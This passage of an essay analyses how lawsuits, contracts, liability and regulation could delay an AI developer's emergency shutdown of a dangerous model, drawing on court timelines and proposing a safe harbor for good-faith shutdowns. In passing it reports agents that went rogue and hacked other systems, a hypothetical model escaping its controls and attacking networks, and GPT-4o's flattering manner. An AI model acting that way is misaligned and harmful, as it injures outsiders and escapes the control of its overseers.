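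A service that people depend on can keep running even after its operator loses in court. In a separate case in Wisconsin, a federal judge gave Enbridge three years to remove part of Line 5 from tribal land. An appeals court agreed in July 2026 that the company was trespassing but threw out the deadline because Enbridge needed a "reasonable opportunity" to build another route, according to Law360's *Enbridge Loses 7th Circ. Wis. Trespass Row, Gets $5.2M Redo*. Hospitals that rely on an AI model could also ask for more time, though they can usually switch software faster than a company can reroute a pipeline.

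### Measures that took effect at once

Lawsuits that delay something attract more attention than orders that everyone obeys, so a list of famous cases exaggerates the risk of delay. The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is an example of an order that courts did not delay. On 10 March 2019, the plane's second crash, in Ethiopia, brought the death toll from the two crashes to 346. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) initially let the planes keep flying, then grounded them by emergency order on 13 March. The order took effect immediately and lasted 20 months, and Boeing supported it publicly. Airlines could have asked a federal appeals court to review the order, but filing a request would not have suspended it.

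Airlines did challenge an earlier grounding. After a DC-10 crashed in Chicago in May 1979 and killed 273 people, the FAA grounded American DC-10s and barred foreign ones from US airspace. Foreign airlines argued that their own governments had certified their planes as safe. In *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981), the D.C. Circuit held that the ban on foreign planes had violated an aviation treaty, but the ban had already ended in July 1979.

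The suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 also took effect the same evening and ended before any court ruled. Both aviation cases involved services that people could replace for a few weeks, and both followed indisputable crashes. A shutdown based on a model's suspicious behavior in testing would have less obvious grounds.

### Why some delays lasted so long

Judges were most willing to delay measures that could not be undone. The Canadian judges repeatedly noted that no court could restore the ostriches once they were killed, whereas a grounded plane can fly again. In this respect, suspending an AI model resembles grounding a plane, and deleting its weights resembles a cull.

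In the Juul case, the speed of the harm mattered more than reversibility, because the company's products could have returned to the shelves after a ban. Vaping harms people over years, so another two weeks of sales made little difference to public health, while an immediate ban could have ruined the company. After the two plane crashes, by contrast, the very next flight might have crashed too. A developer defending a shutdown would want the judge to see its model as a similarly immediate danger, which requires evidence of what the model could do in the next few hours.

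The time between the decision and its enforcement also mattered. The ostrich farm had a month to find a lawyer, Enbridge had six months, and airlines had no time.

Finally, some governments moved slowly by choice. The Canadian agency agreed to wait for one ruling, and Wales spent two months considering an exception for Shambo. These totals therefore overstate how long a lawsuit can delay an opponent that moves as fast as it can. They could also understate the delay, because the governments had full-time lawyers and clear statutes on their side, and a small AI developer might have neither.

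### How a developer could get an order lifted

A developer under a temporary restraining order (TRO) would normally first ask the judge who issued it to lift it. If the judge refuses, appealing is harder than it sounds.

Federal law allows an immediate appeal against an injunction but does not mention TROs. Appeals courts usually refuse to hear appeals against TROs, because the orders expire soon and the trial judge has not finished considering the matter. They make an exception when a TRO works like an injunction. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), the US Supreme Court allowed an appeal because the trial judge had extended a TRO beyond the time limit in the rules. Some appeals courts will also hear an appeal when the order would do irreparable damage before it expired.

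Two cases from 2025 show how much this exception matters. President Trump fired Hampton Dellinger, who led an agency that protects federal whistleblowers, on 7 February. Judge Amy Berman Jackson reinstated him on 10 February and issued a temporary restraining order (TRO) two days later. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the government's appeal on 15 February because the order was only a TRO, and the Supreme Court postponed its decision until the TRO was about to expire. Dellinger stayed in office until 5 March, 23 days after his reinstatement, when the D.C. Circuit suspended Jackson's final ruling.

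In the second case, a judge in Boston issued a TRO on 10 March that made the government keep paying grants for training teachers. In *Department of Education v. California*, the Supreme Court decided that this order resembled a preliminary injunction and suspended it on 4 April, 25 days after it was issued and three days before it was due to expire. A developer would argue that an order to keep a dangerous model running deserves the same treatment, since the damage could be complete before the order expired.

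If the appeals court accepts the case, the developer would ask for a stay pending appeal, which suspends the trial judge's order until the appeal is over. *Nken v. Holder* (2009), a case about a Cameroonian man facing deportation, sets out four questions for the court:

- Has the applicant made a strong showing that it is likely to win?
- Will the applicant suffer irreparable injury without a stay?
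- Will a stay substantially injure the other parties?
- Where does the public interest lie?

The first two factors matter most, and a mere possibility of injury is not enough. Showing injury is slightly harder for a developer whose model is attacking other people, because those people suffer much of the harm. The developer would also have to point to its own liability and loss of control, and rely on the public interest for the rest of its argument. A government defending its own shutdown order has an easier case, because courts treat its interest and the public's as the same.

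Even these four questions can take days to answer, so the appeals court may first grant an administrative stay. A stay of a few hours might be enough for the developer, because it could lawfully stop every copy in that time. Judges would foresee this, but they could be reassured that stopping the copies is reversible. They would be far more cautious about staying an order against deletion, since the developer could erase the weights before the court finished its review.

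A developer that cannot appeal can still ask for a writ of mandamus, a higher court's order that a judge correct a serious error. In *Cheney v. United States District Court* (2004), the Supreme Court said that the applicant must have no other adequate remedy and a "clear and indisputable" right to the writ, and that the higher court must also consider the writ appropriate. When lawyers are unsure whether an appeals court can hear an appeal, they often ask it to treat the appeal as a request for mandamus if it cannot. This adds almost no time, but few requests succeed.

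### How long the Supreme Court takes

The last resort is the Supreme Court's emergency docket, where the justices decide urgent requests on written arguments, usually without a hearing. An application goes first to the justice responsible for that part of the country, who can act alone or refer it to the full court. A single justice can act within hours. On 25 February 2025, a trial judge gave the government until midnight the next day to pay foreign aid bills. The government applied to the Supreme Court on the evening of the deadline, and Chief Justice Roberts suspended the order that night. The full court ruled against the government a week later.

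Rulings by the full court vary much more, as these applications from 2025 illustrate.

| Case | Subject | Filed | Ruling | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* | Imminent deportation of Venezuelan detainees | 18 April | 19 April (temporary halt) | Less than 1 day |
| *Noem v. Abrego Garcia* | Return of a wrongly deported man | 7 April | 10 April | 3 days |
| *Department of Education v. California* | Teacher-training grants | 26 March | 4 April | 9 days |
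| *Trump v. Boyle* | Firing of product safety commissioners | 2 July | 23 July | 21 days |
| *McMahon v. New York* | Mass layoffs at the Department of Education | 6 June | 14 July | 38 days |
| *Trump v. Illinois* | National Guard troops in Chicago | 17 October | 23 December | 67 days |

The fastest rulings involved people whom the government might move beyond a court's reach, and the slowest involved policies that had already been in dispute for weeks. An AI system causing more damage every hour would probably belong with the fast cases. But the government was a party to all six cases, and the justices might give less attention to a private developer's contract dispute with a customer, particularly if the case began in a state court and raised no federal question. The developer would then have to rely on the state's appeals courts.

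### The execution of Daniel Lewis Lee

The federal government's execution of Daniel Lewis Lee in July 2020 shows how fast appeals can go when one side does everything possible to hurry them. Lee had been sentenced to death for murdering a family of three, and his would be the first federal execution in 17 years. CBS News' *U.S. carries out the first federal execution in 17 years* reports that an appeals court removed one obstacle on Sunday 12 July, when it overturned a hold that the victims' relatives had won because they feared catching COVID-19 on the way to the execution.

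Lee's execution was due at 4 p.m. on Monday in Terre Haute, Indiana. Less than seven hours earlier, Judge Tanya Chutkan in Washington ordered the government to wait while she considered challenges to the lethal drug, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *US Supreme Court says lethal injection executions can go ahead* (2020). The government went to the Supreme Court without waiting for the D.C. Circuit to rule. The docket in SCOTUSblog's *Barr v. Lee* (2020) lists the government's application, Lee's response and the government's reply, all on that Monday.

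Chutkan's order was still in force at 4 p.m. The D.C. Circuit left it in place just after midnight, and the Supreme Court lifted it 5–4 shortly after 2 a.m., according to Courthouse News. Officials called the witnesses back for an execution at 4 a.m.

By then Lee was strapped to the gurney, but his lawyers pointed out that an Arkansas court's stay from December 2019 was still in effect. He stayed on the gurney while prosecutors asked another appeals court to lift it. The court did so at 7:36 a.m. local time, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *Federal Government Ends Death Penalty Hiatus with Rushed Early Morning Execution*. The Marshall Project's *Witnesses to the Execution* (2020) gives the time of death as 8:07 a.m., 16 hours and 7 minutes behind schedule.

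| Period | Time lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| 4 p.m. to shortly after 2 a.m. | About 10 hours | Chutkan's order |
| Shortly after 2 a.m. to 4 a.m. | Nearly 2 hours | Bringing back staff and witnesses |
| 4 a.m. to 7:36 a.m. | 3 hours 36 minutes | The older stay from Arkansas |
| 7:36 a.m. to 8:07 a.m. | 31 minutes | Carrying out the execution |

More than a fifth of the delay came from an old stay that the government had failed to get lifted in advance. Lee's lawyer, Ruth Friedman, says in the Equal Justice Initiative's *Federal Government Executes Daniel Lee Despite Opposition from Victims' Family* that officials first insisted the stay was no obstacle. A developer facing petitions in several courts could make the same mistake, since overturning one order leaves the others in force.

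The government had probably learned from this by the time it executed Wesley Purkey two days later, yet the delay was almost as long. The Supreme Court ruled at about 2:45 a.m., and Purkey died more than 15 hours after the planned time, according to the Death Penalty Information Center's *U.S. Government Hurriedly Executes Wesley Purkey After Overnight Rulings*. A delay of about 15 hours therefore seems realistic for a determined government that must go through three levels of courts.

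An AI case could go faster or slower than these execution cases. Delaying an execution endangered nobody outside the prison, and a death is irreversible, so the judges had good reason to read carefully. They might rule within an hour or two if a model were disabling hospitals. But the Justice Department had expected the execution lawsuits for months and had its arguments ready, while a developer surprised by an order at 5 p.m. would have to find its lawyers, explain the model to them and write the papers that evening.

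### The rule against last-minute stays

The Supreme Court relied partly on *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019) when it lifted Chutkan's order. Russell Bucklew, a Missouri prisoner with a rare disease, argued that lethal injection would cause him terrible pain. He filed that suit 12 days before his 2014 execution date, and the case was still going five years later. The Court ruled against him and said that last-minute stays "should be the extreme exception, not the norm". Judges may refuse a stay because the prisoner could have sued earlier or seems to be suing to buy time.

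The Court has applied the principle strictly. In *Dunn v. Ray* (2019), a Muslim prisoner in Alabama wanted his imam beside him at his execution. He sued ten days beforehand, and the Court let the execution go ahead, ruling that he had waited too long. Justice Elena Kagan objected in dissent that the prison had refused his request only five days before he sued.

This rule would help a developer that had announced a retirement weeks earlier and received a petition on the final evening. It would do little in an emergency. A hospital that learns of a shutdown at noon and files at 3 p.m. has not delayed, and if it had sued the month before, a judge would probably have dismissed the case because no shutdown was imminent. An advocate who had prepared papers long in advance could also argue that an earlier suit would have been dismissed. The rule also comes from cases about executions, in which the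 state has a particular interest in carrying out a sentence on time, though courts have long refused other emergency orders to people who delayed without good reason.

### A timeline for an AI shutdown

Suppose a developer decides at noon on Monday to stop a dangerous model at 6 p.m., to give hospitals a few hours to switch to something else. One hospital goes to a federal judge, who issues a temporary restraining order at 5 p.m. without hearing from the developer. The table shows three possible responses, with times in hours after noon.

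| Step | Judge relents | Overnight appeals | Slow appeals | Basis for the timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRO issued | 5 | 5 | 5 | Guess |
| Trial judge reconsiders | 8 (lifts it) | 8 (refuses) | 53 (refuses) | 8 is a guess; 53 allows the two days' notice in Rule 65 |
| Appeals court responds | Not needed | 14 (refuses) | 125 (dismisses the appeal) | 14 is a guess; 125 allows three days, as in Dellinger's case |
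| Supreme Court rules | Not needed | 22 (lifts it) | 341 (lifts it) | 17 hours after the TRO, as in Lee's case; nine days, as in the teacher-training case |
| Delay beyond 6 p.m. | 2 hours | 16 hours | 335 hours | |

The table omits the best case because it involves no delay. In that case, either the judge refuses the hospital's request, as a Vermont judge refused Seth Brunell's on the day he filed it, or the developer stops the model before the judge acts.

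In the slow case, the Supreme Court rules exactly when a 14-day temporary restraining order would expire, so the appeals save no time. If the justices also refused to lift the order and the trial judge extended it for another 14 days, the model would run until hour 677, which is 671 hours late. A preliminary injunction could then add months, although the developer could appeal it immediately. Such a long delay would require several judges in a row to ignore evidence of danger, so it is very unlikely for a model that is visibly attacking people. It is more plausible when the evidence is technical and the experts disagree.

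The least certain number is the five hours for a judge to order a developer to keep a dangerous model running. No American court is known to have issued such an order, so nobody knows whether one would do so that quickly, or at all. The appeals court's six hours in the overnight case is also a guess. The 17 hours from the TRO to the Supreme Court's ruling comes from a case that the government had prepared for, so a private developer would probably take longer.

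If a government orders the shutdown and the developer disagrees, the model goes off first, and the developer then asks a court to let it back on. On the Juul timetable, an appeals court could suspend the government's order about 24 hours later, and the model could then run for 18 days before the judges received the last written argument. Anthropic failed to get a similar pause from the same court in April 2026, which suggests that judges are more cautious when the government cites national security.

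In the hospital's case, the six hours' notice makes the delay possible. If the developer stopped the model at noon and helped the hospital switch afterwards, the hospital could ask only for a restart.

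## Whether legal risk makes developers wait

The law could delay a shutdown even if nobody files a petition. For example, a developer might give hospitals six hours' notice because its lawyers advised it to. During those hours, the lawyers would read contracts, brief the board and arrange to save evidence, and no appeals court could shorten the wait.

This argument is based on what lawyers have reason to advise, not on a documented delay. OpenAI, for example, took a day to withdraw its faulty GPT-4o update and gave an engineering reason for taking that long. But legal advice is usually confidential, so outsiders would seldom learn that it had slowed a shutdown. Better evidence comes from the size of each legal risk and from how companies have behaved when stopping a product was expensive.

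### Customer contracts

Customers are the people most likely to sue over a sudden shutdown, but their contracts limit what they could recover. Anthropic's commercial terms in 2025 let the company suspend service if it reasonably believed the service was at risk or under attack, and denied liability for the customer's resulting losses. Both Anthropic and OpenAI generally limited a business customer's damages to the fees it had paid in the previous 12 months, and excluded lost profits. A hospital that had paid $2 million in that period could therefore recover at most $2 million, even if the shutdown cost it $10 million.

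A careful lawyer might still hesitate over the wording. Anthropic's clause dealt with dangers to its service, and a model that attacks outsiders may leave the service working. OpenAI's consumer terms allowed it to suspend users whose own conduct could cause harm, which doesn't describe a model that misbehaves by itself. A developer could remove the doubt by adding a right to suspend any model that it reasonably considers dangerous.

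Promises about notice are a smaller problem than they look. Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, but a developer can argue that an emergency suspension is not a retirement. Some business customers also buy a guarantee of 99.9% availability. A shutdown of more than 43 minutes in a 30-day month would break that guarantee, but the usual remedy is a credit against future bills.

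A contract that limits the damages a developer owes for a shutdown could make a court slightly more likely to block the shutdown. In *AB v CD* (2014), the English Court of Appeal held that a contractual limit on damages could help justify an interim injunction, because money awarded later would not cover the claimant's full loss. An American judge might reason similarly, though the developer could answer that the customer had agreed to bear that loss.

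### Shareholder suits

Shareholders could sue over revenue lost in a shutdown, but they would probably lose. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted properly if they made an informed decision in good faith and had no personal stake in it. A court would review how the directors made the decision rather than whether it was right, even if they had switched off a model for a week and the danger proved imaginary.

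The requirement to be informed could cause some delay. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors liable for approving the sale of a company after a two-hour meeting with almost no written analysis. A nervous lawyer might cite that case to ask for another report before a shutdown. But those directors faced no emergency that justified their haste, and Delaware changed its law the following year to let companies protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

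Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), filed before its planned share offering, explains that directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. OpenAI has the same legal form. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the law professor Stavros Gadinis says this form could have mattered at Twitter. According to him, Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Elon Musk's very high offer even if they thought he would run the platform badly, whereas the directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the public.

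That freedom also protects a board that decides to keep a dangerous model running for revenue. Outsiders have little power to object. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the company's board. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026), an adviser on AI standards points out that outside shareholders who want to enforce the trust's terms in court must hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and keep that stake throughout the lawsuit.

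Directors face more legal risk from ignoring a danger than from acting on it too soon. Boeing kept the 737 MAX in service after the first of its two crashes, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to monitor safety and for how they responded to that crash. A Delaware judge let the main claims proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million.

### Competition law

A developer that decides alone to stop its own model faces no antitrust risk. The risk arises when rivals agree to stop together, because American law generally forbids competitors from jointly restricting what they sell. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. Good motives are a weak defense. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competing on price would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition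 itself was dangerous.

This matters because some developers think they can slow down only as a group. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a credible slowdown would require several leading labs in different countries to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. A lawyer would want government approval before any such deal. During the pandemic, US competition authorities promised to answer companies' questions about joint projects within seven days. That was fast by their standards, but it would be too slow for a model that was spreading through other people's computers.

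Competition law is therefore a serious obstacle to a joint pause in development but a minor one in an emergency. If one developer finds that a flaw in widely used software lets its model escape its controls, it can stop its own model and warn everyone else, and each rival can then decide independently what to do. Rivals that make similar decisions don't break the law unless they agreed to make them. The companies would run more risk if they discussed when to restart their models, or promised not to take one another's customers during the outage.

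### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

The duty to keep evidence can cover a wide range of data. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs for the copyright suits. According to LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025), the order covered temporary chats, answers sent through the API and conversations with customized versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised users that it would normally erase deleted chats within 30 days.

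OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that the order didn't apply to the versions of ChatGPT for large companies and universities, or to API customers whose contracts forbade OpenAI to store anything. OpenAI complained that the order broke its privacy promises, asked Wang to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. It still had to keep saving new logs for 136 days, until 26 September.

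After that, OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the news publishers had identified. These duties came from an agreement between OpenAI and the publishers, which the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York approved in October.

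The order is good evidence that a court can interfere with deletion for a long time, even when the company objects and has made promises to its customers. But it left OpenAI free to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT that August.

A developer has to save evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, even if no court has ordered it to. In the noon example, that would be when it learned that its model had broken into a customer's network. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act if a party failed to take reasonable steps to keep electronic evidence, the loss harmed the other side and the evidence can't be replaced. If the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume that the evidence was unfavorable to that party, or decide the case against the party outright.

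Lawyers might ask engineers to copy the contents of the servers' memory before stopping the model, since stopping it would erase some of that information. The engineers could first cut the model's connection to the outside world, which would remove most of the danger while they made the copies. They could save time by having the model record its actions somewhere else from the start.

### Liability for keeping the model running

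A developer that knows its model is dangerous and leaves it running can be sued by the people it injures. Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of negligence in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor. A person is negligent for failing to take a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that stopping a model for a day would cost the developer and its customers $20 million, and that the model could otherwise do $1 billion of damage. The developer should stop if it thinks the chance of that damage is above 2%. Juries don't calculate like this, but they tend to be harsh on companies that knew of a danger and did nothing.

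Unlike customers, strangers whose networks the model breaks into have signed no contract with the developer, so no clause limits what they can recover. A lawyer comparing the two groups' potential claims would usually advise the developer to shut the model down.

Plaintiffs may not even have to prove carelessness, because under product liability law a seller can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. American courts are still deciding whether that applies to AI, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed such claims to proceed against the maker of a chatbot app that a teenager had used before killing himself. From 9 December 2026, European Union countries must apply a directive that treats software as a product and makes its maker liable for defects that cause injury or property damage. Under the directive, the maker can also be liable for failing to supply a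 safety update.

State AI laws add less pressure than their publicity suggests. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety procedures, follow them and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, requires reports within 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* describes both as transparency laws, and neither directly orders a developer to switch off a dangerous model. But a developer could violate SB 53 by breaking a published promise to stop a model in certain circumstances.

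The EU's AI Act goes further. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents without undue delay. For AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, the Act will require providers to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system immediately if they have reason to think it breaks the rules. Once that duty applies, a lawyer who advised a provider to wait would be advising it to break the law.

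Liability is a weaker deterrent against the worst outcomes. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). A company can't pay more than it owns, so a disaster ten times larger than its assets would cost its shareholders no more than one that just bankrupted it. A shutdown would also certainly lose the developer revenue now, while a lawsuit might come years later and the developer might win it. An executive could therefore rationally keep the system running, even if that was a terrible gamble for everyone else.

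### Laws that protect early safety measures

A developer might worry that a shutdown would look like an admission of fault. Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence limits this risk for injuries that have already happened. If a company repairs a staircase after someone falls, the victim can't use the repair to prove that the company was negligent or that the staircase was defective. Similarly, if a model attacked a customer's network at 10 a.m. and the developer shut it down at noon, the customer couldn't use the shutdown to prove that the model was defective. The customer could use the shutdown for other purposes, such as showing that a shutdown had been possible if the developer denied that.

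The protection is weaker in California, where several leading developers are based. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court decided that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply when a plaintiff sues a manufacturer under strict product liability. The court doubted that a mass producer would leave a product unsafe, and risk many more claims, just to keep one repair out of evidence. That reasoning applies well to AI developers, since a running model can harm more people every hour. Rule 407 also doesn't help a developer against customers who sue over the shutdown itself.

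The doctrine of private necessity protects people who damage someone else's property to avoid a greater harm, but they may still have to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a ship's crew kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they wore through. The ship battered the dock, and the state's highest court made the shipowner pay $500, even though it agreed that the crew had acted prudently.

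A developer could make the same argument, saying that it had to interrupt a hospital's service to protect thousands of strangers. A court that followed *Vincent* would let the shutdown go ahead and decide afterwards who pays for the damage, which is the best order in an emergency. But the doctrine covers interference with property, and a customer would normally sue under its contract. The customer could also argue that the developer had caused the emergency by building a dangerous model.

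Statutes can offer firmer protection. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability for restricting, in good faith, material they consider violent, harassing or otherwise objectionable. Federal law also protects banks from suits by customers whose transactions they report as suspicious. Congress wrote both laws so that companies would act without waiting for proof.

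### Product recalls and power shutoffs

Research on product recalls shows that companies often wait, but the reasons are less clear. *Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert and colleagues, 2017) examined investigations of car defects and found that manufacturers took longer to recall cars with more severe problems. Fear of lawsuits could explain this, since a recall for a severe defect invites larger claims, but so could the cost of the repair or the time needed to understand a complicated fault. The study also found that investors punished delay, which gives executives a reason to hurry.

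General Motors is a better-documented example of lawyers' influence. In 2014 it began recalling about 2.6 million cars with an ignition switch that could turn off the engine and disable the airbags. Some of its engineers had known about the fault for roughly a decade. A company fund accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom the company hired to investigate, reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the lawyers didn't want any. In-house lawyers also settled cases without alerting senior executives to the pattern.

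Outside lawyers had warned the company that a jury might award punitive damages for its failure to act, and Valukas did not find that lawyers had told it not to recall the cars. The greater danger for an AI developer may therefore be that engineers avoid writing down their suspicions, so the person with the power to stop the model never hears about them. That would delay a shutdown much longer than reading a contract would.

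The closest comparison to switching off an AI service is cutting off electricity. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a California utility, cuts power in dangerous weather so that its lines don't start fires. In October 2018 it did this for about 60,000 customers. The next month one of its lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people, and the company soon filed for bankruptcy because of its liability for fires. In October 2019 a single shutoff affected more than 700,000 customers. Liability for failing to act had apparently made the company much more willing to cut power, and many Californians thought it was doing so too often.

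A customer then sued over the 2019 shutoffs, seeking $2.5 billion for everyone affected. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the suit could not proceed because it would interfere with the state commission that regulates utilities. An AI developer has no such regulator to rely on, but its contracts limit damages. Some of the affected customers needed electricity for medical equipment, which is a reason to be cautious about making developers fear liability more.

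### Anthropic's pauses in training and release

Anthropic delayed its own work several times in 2026 despite the cost. It paused some training after agents went rogue and hacked other systems, as Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In late November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks a very substantial delay in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also delayed the general release of new frontier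 models until it had improved its filters against misuse.

Anthropic's share-offering documents disclose a delay of more than a month, possibly the same one, to protect model weights from theft. They also say that safety measures could slow the company's progress and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Sharma reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or withhold a model after assessing its risks. The chief executive and an officer responsible for the company's scaling policy have the final say on whether those assessments and the resulting plans are adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on other companies' AI already posing similar risks.

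Opinions differ on how much weight this deserves. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's S-1 filing that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The six-week delay announced a month later is evidence against the second claim, though it falls far short of the industry-wide slowdown that Amodei wants.

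The pauses show that a developer can accept a commercial loss without waiting for a court or a regulator. They are weaker evidence about an emergency shutdown, because postponing a new model doesn't break a contract or take away a service that customers, such as hospitals, rely on. The government's disputed claim that Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable 5 would be more relevant if true, but the refusal would reflect a disagreement about the danger and not necessarily legal advice.

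The loss of revenue is unlikely to stop Anthropic from switching off a model. Sharma suggests that boards ask their finance chiefs to plan for a 90-day delay. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day, and its cash at $131 billion. If every model were off for 90 days and customers paid nothing, the company would lose about $16.4 billion in revenue, equal to an eighth of its cash. It would still have to pay for computing and staff, and might lose many customers permanently. Anthropic could survive this, but a small developer with only one product might not.

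### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests that users can delay a withdrawal without going to court. Some users who protested in August 2025 said they had lost a companion or a collaborator. OpenAI restored the model in response, and it stayed available for another six months. Before the final withdrawal in February 2026, OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, but thousands of people signed petitions to keep it.

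The best-known lawsuits over GPT-4o came from people who thought it should never have been released in that form. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November. The plaintiffs alleged that the model's flattering, agreeable manner had contributed to suicides and delusions. OpenAI also faced protests for taking the model away, but the lawsuits over supplying it were by far the more serious legal risk.

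Seth Brunell's request to a Vermont court came a month after the withdrawal and failed within a day. If that is typical, a developer's lawyers have more reason to worry about the publicity from a user's lawsuit than about the result. But a company that had faced protests from users could easily hesitate to switch off a popular model on weak evidence, and users' anger would then delay the shutdown without a court order.

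### Suspension and deletion

Keeping the weights reduces almost every legal risk of a shutdown, because it lets the developer correct a mistake. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its 2025 commitment to preserve retired models: it wanted to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors". It called preserving them a small and low-cost step. Running old models for the public is much more expensive and complicated, and Anthropic says this is why it currently has to retire them.

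| Legal risk | Suspending a model and keeping its weights | Deleting every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | The developer can restore service, which limits their losses | Nobody can restore that model, whatever the contract says |
| Shareholders | The company still has the asset | Directors must explain why they destroyed something very expensive to replace |
| Evidence | Low if the developer also saves its logs | A judge may punish the loss if a lawsuit was likely |
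| Emergency court orders | Less reason to intervene, except for customers who need the service | The loss is irreparable, so a judge has a strong reason to intervene |

A preservation policy also speeds up legal advice. If every permitted shutdown method keeps the model's weights and logs, lawyers have much less to check before engineers stop the model.

### A safe harbor for good-faith shutdowns

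Legislators could reduce the remaining risk with a safe harbor, a rule that protects people from liability if they meet certain conditions. Wilf-Townsend, the Georgetown professor who thinks courts are too slow for AI, recommends "clear safe harbors" as one alternative to private lawsuits. He argues that uncertainty about liability already changes behavior, since a hospital may rationally avoid AI tools until it knows the rules. A developer unsure whether it may switch off a model could likewise rationally wait.

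Most proposals to protect AI developers cover harm caused by their models. The RISE Act, introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis in 2025, would have shielded developers that published information about their models from some suits over professionals' use of AI. A law like that makes it cheaper to leave a model running. A safe harbor for shutdowns would instead make it cheaper to turn a model off, because it would protect the developer from customers' claims over the shutdown. The developer would still be liable to anyone the model had already injured.

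One objection is that a developer could invent a danger to escape an unprofitable contract or to cut off a startup that had built a rival product on its model. A similar problem arose under section 230 when Malwarebytes, a security software company, labeled a competitor's programs as potentially unwanted and blocked them. In *Enigma Software v. Malwarebytes* (2019), a federal appeals court in California held that the statute does not protect a company that blocks a competitor's software to stifle competition.

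That ruling limits abuse, but it also shows the weakness of a test based on motives. A customer can always allege bad faith, and finding out what executives were thinking may take years of litigation. The developer would then have a defense, but little of the certainty its lawyers wanted from the safe harbor. Conditions that a judge can check from documents would work better. The law could protect a developer that suspends a model if it keeps the weights and logs, records its evidence before the shutdown or within hours of it, and reports to a regulator within a day. It could also require the developer to suspend the model for all customers who face the same danger, which would discourage it from using safety as an excuse to drop one of them.

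The protection should also cover injunctions. If a statute abolished damages but left the customer with a valid claim for breach of contract, a judge could decide, as in the English case about limits on damages, that the customer's loss was irreparable and order the developer to turn the model back on. Under a better statute, a suspension that met the conditions would not be a breach for the first few days. After that, the developer would have to defend the suspension with evidence or restore the service.

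Such a law would probably help large developers only modestly, because their contracts and finances already let them stop a model quickly. It would help smaller companies more, especially those that have promised hospitals or other essential services an uninterrupted supply. A few days of legal certainty could give them enough time to find out whether the danger was real.
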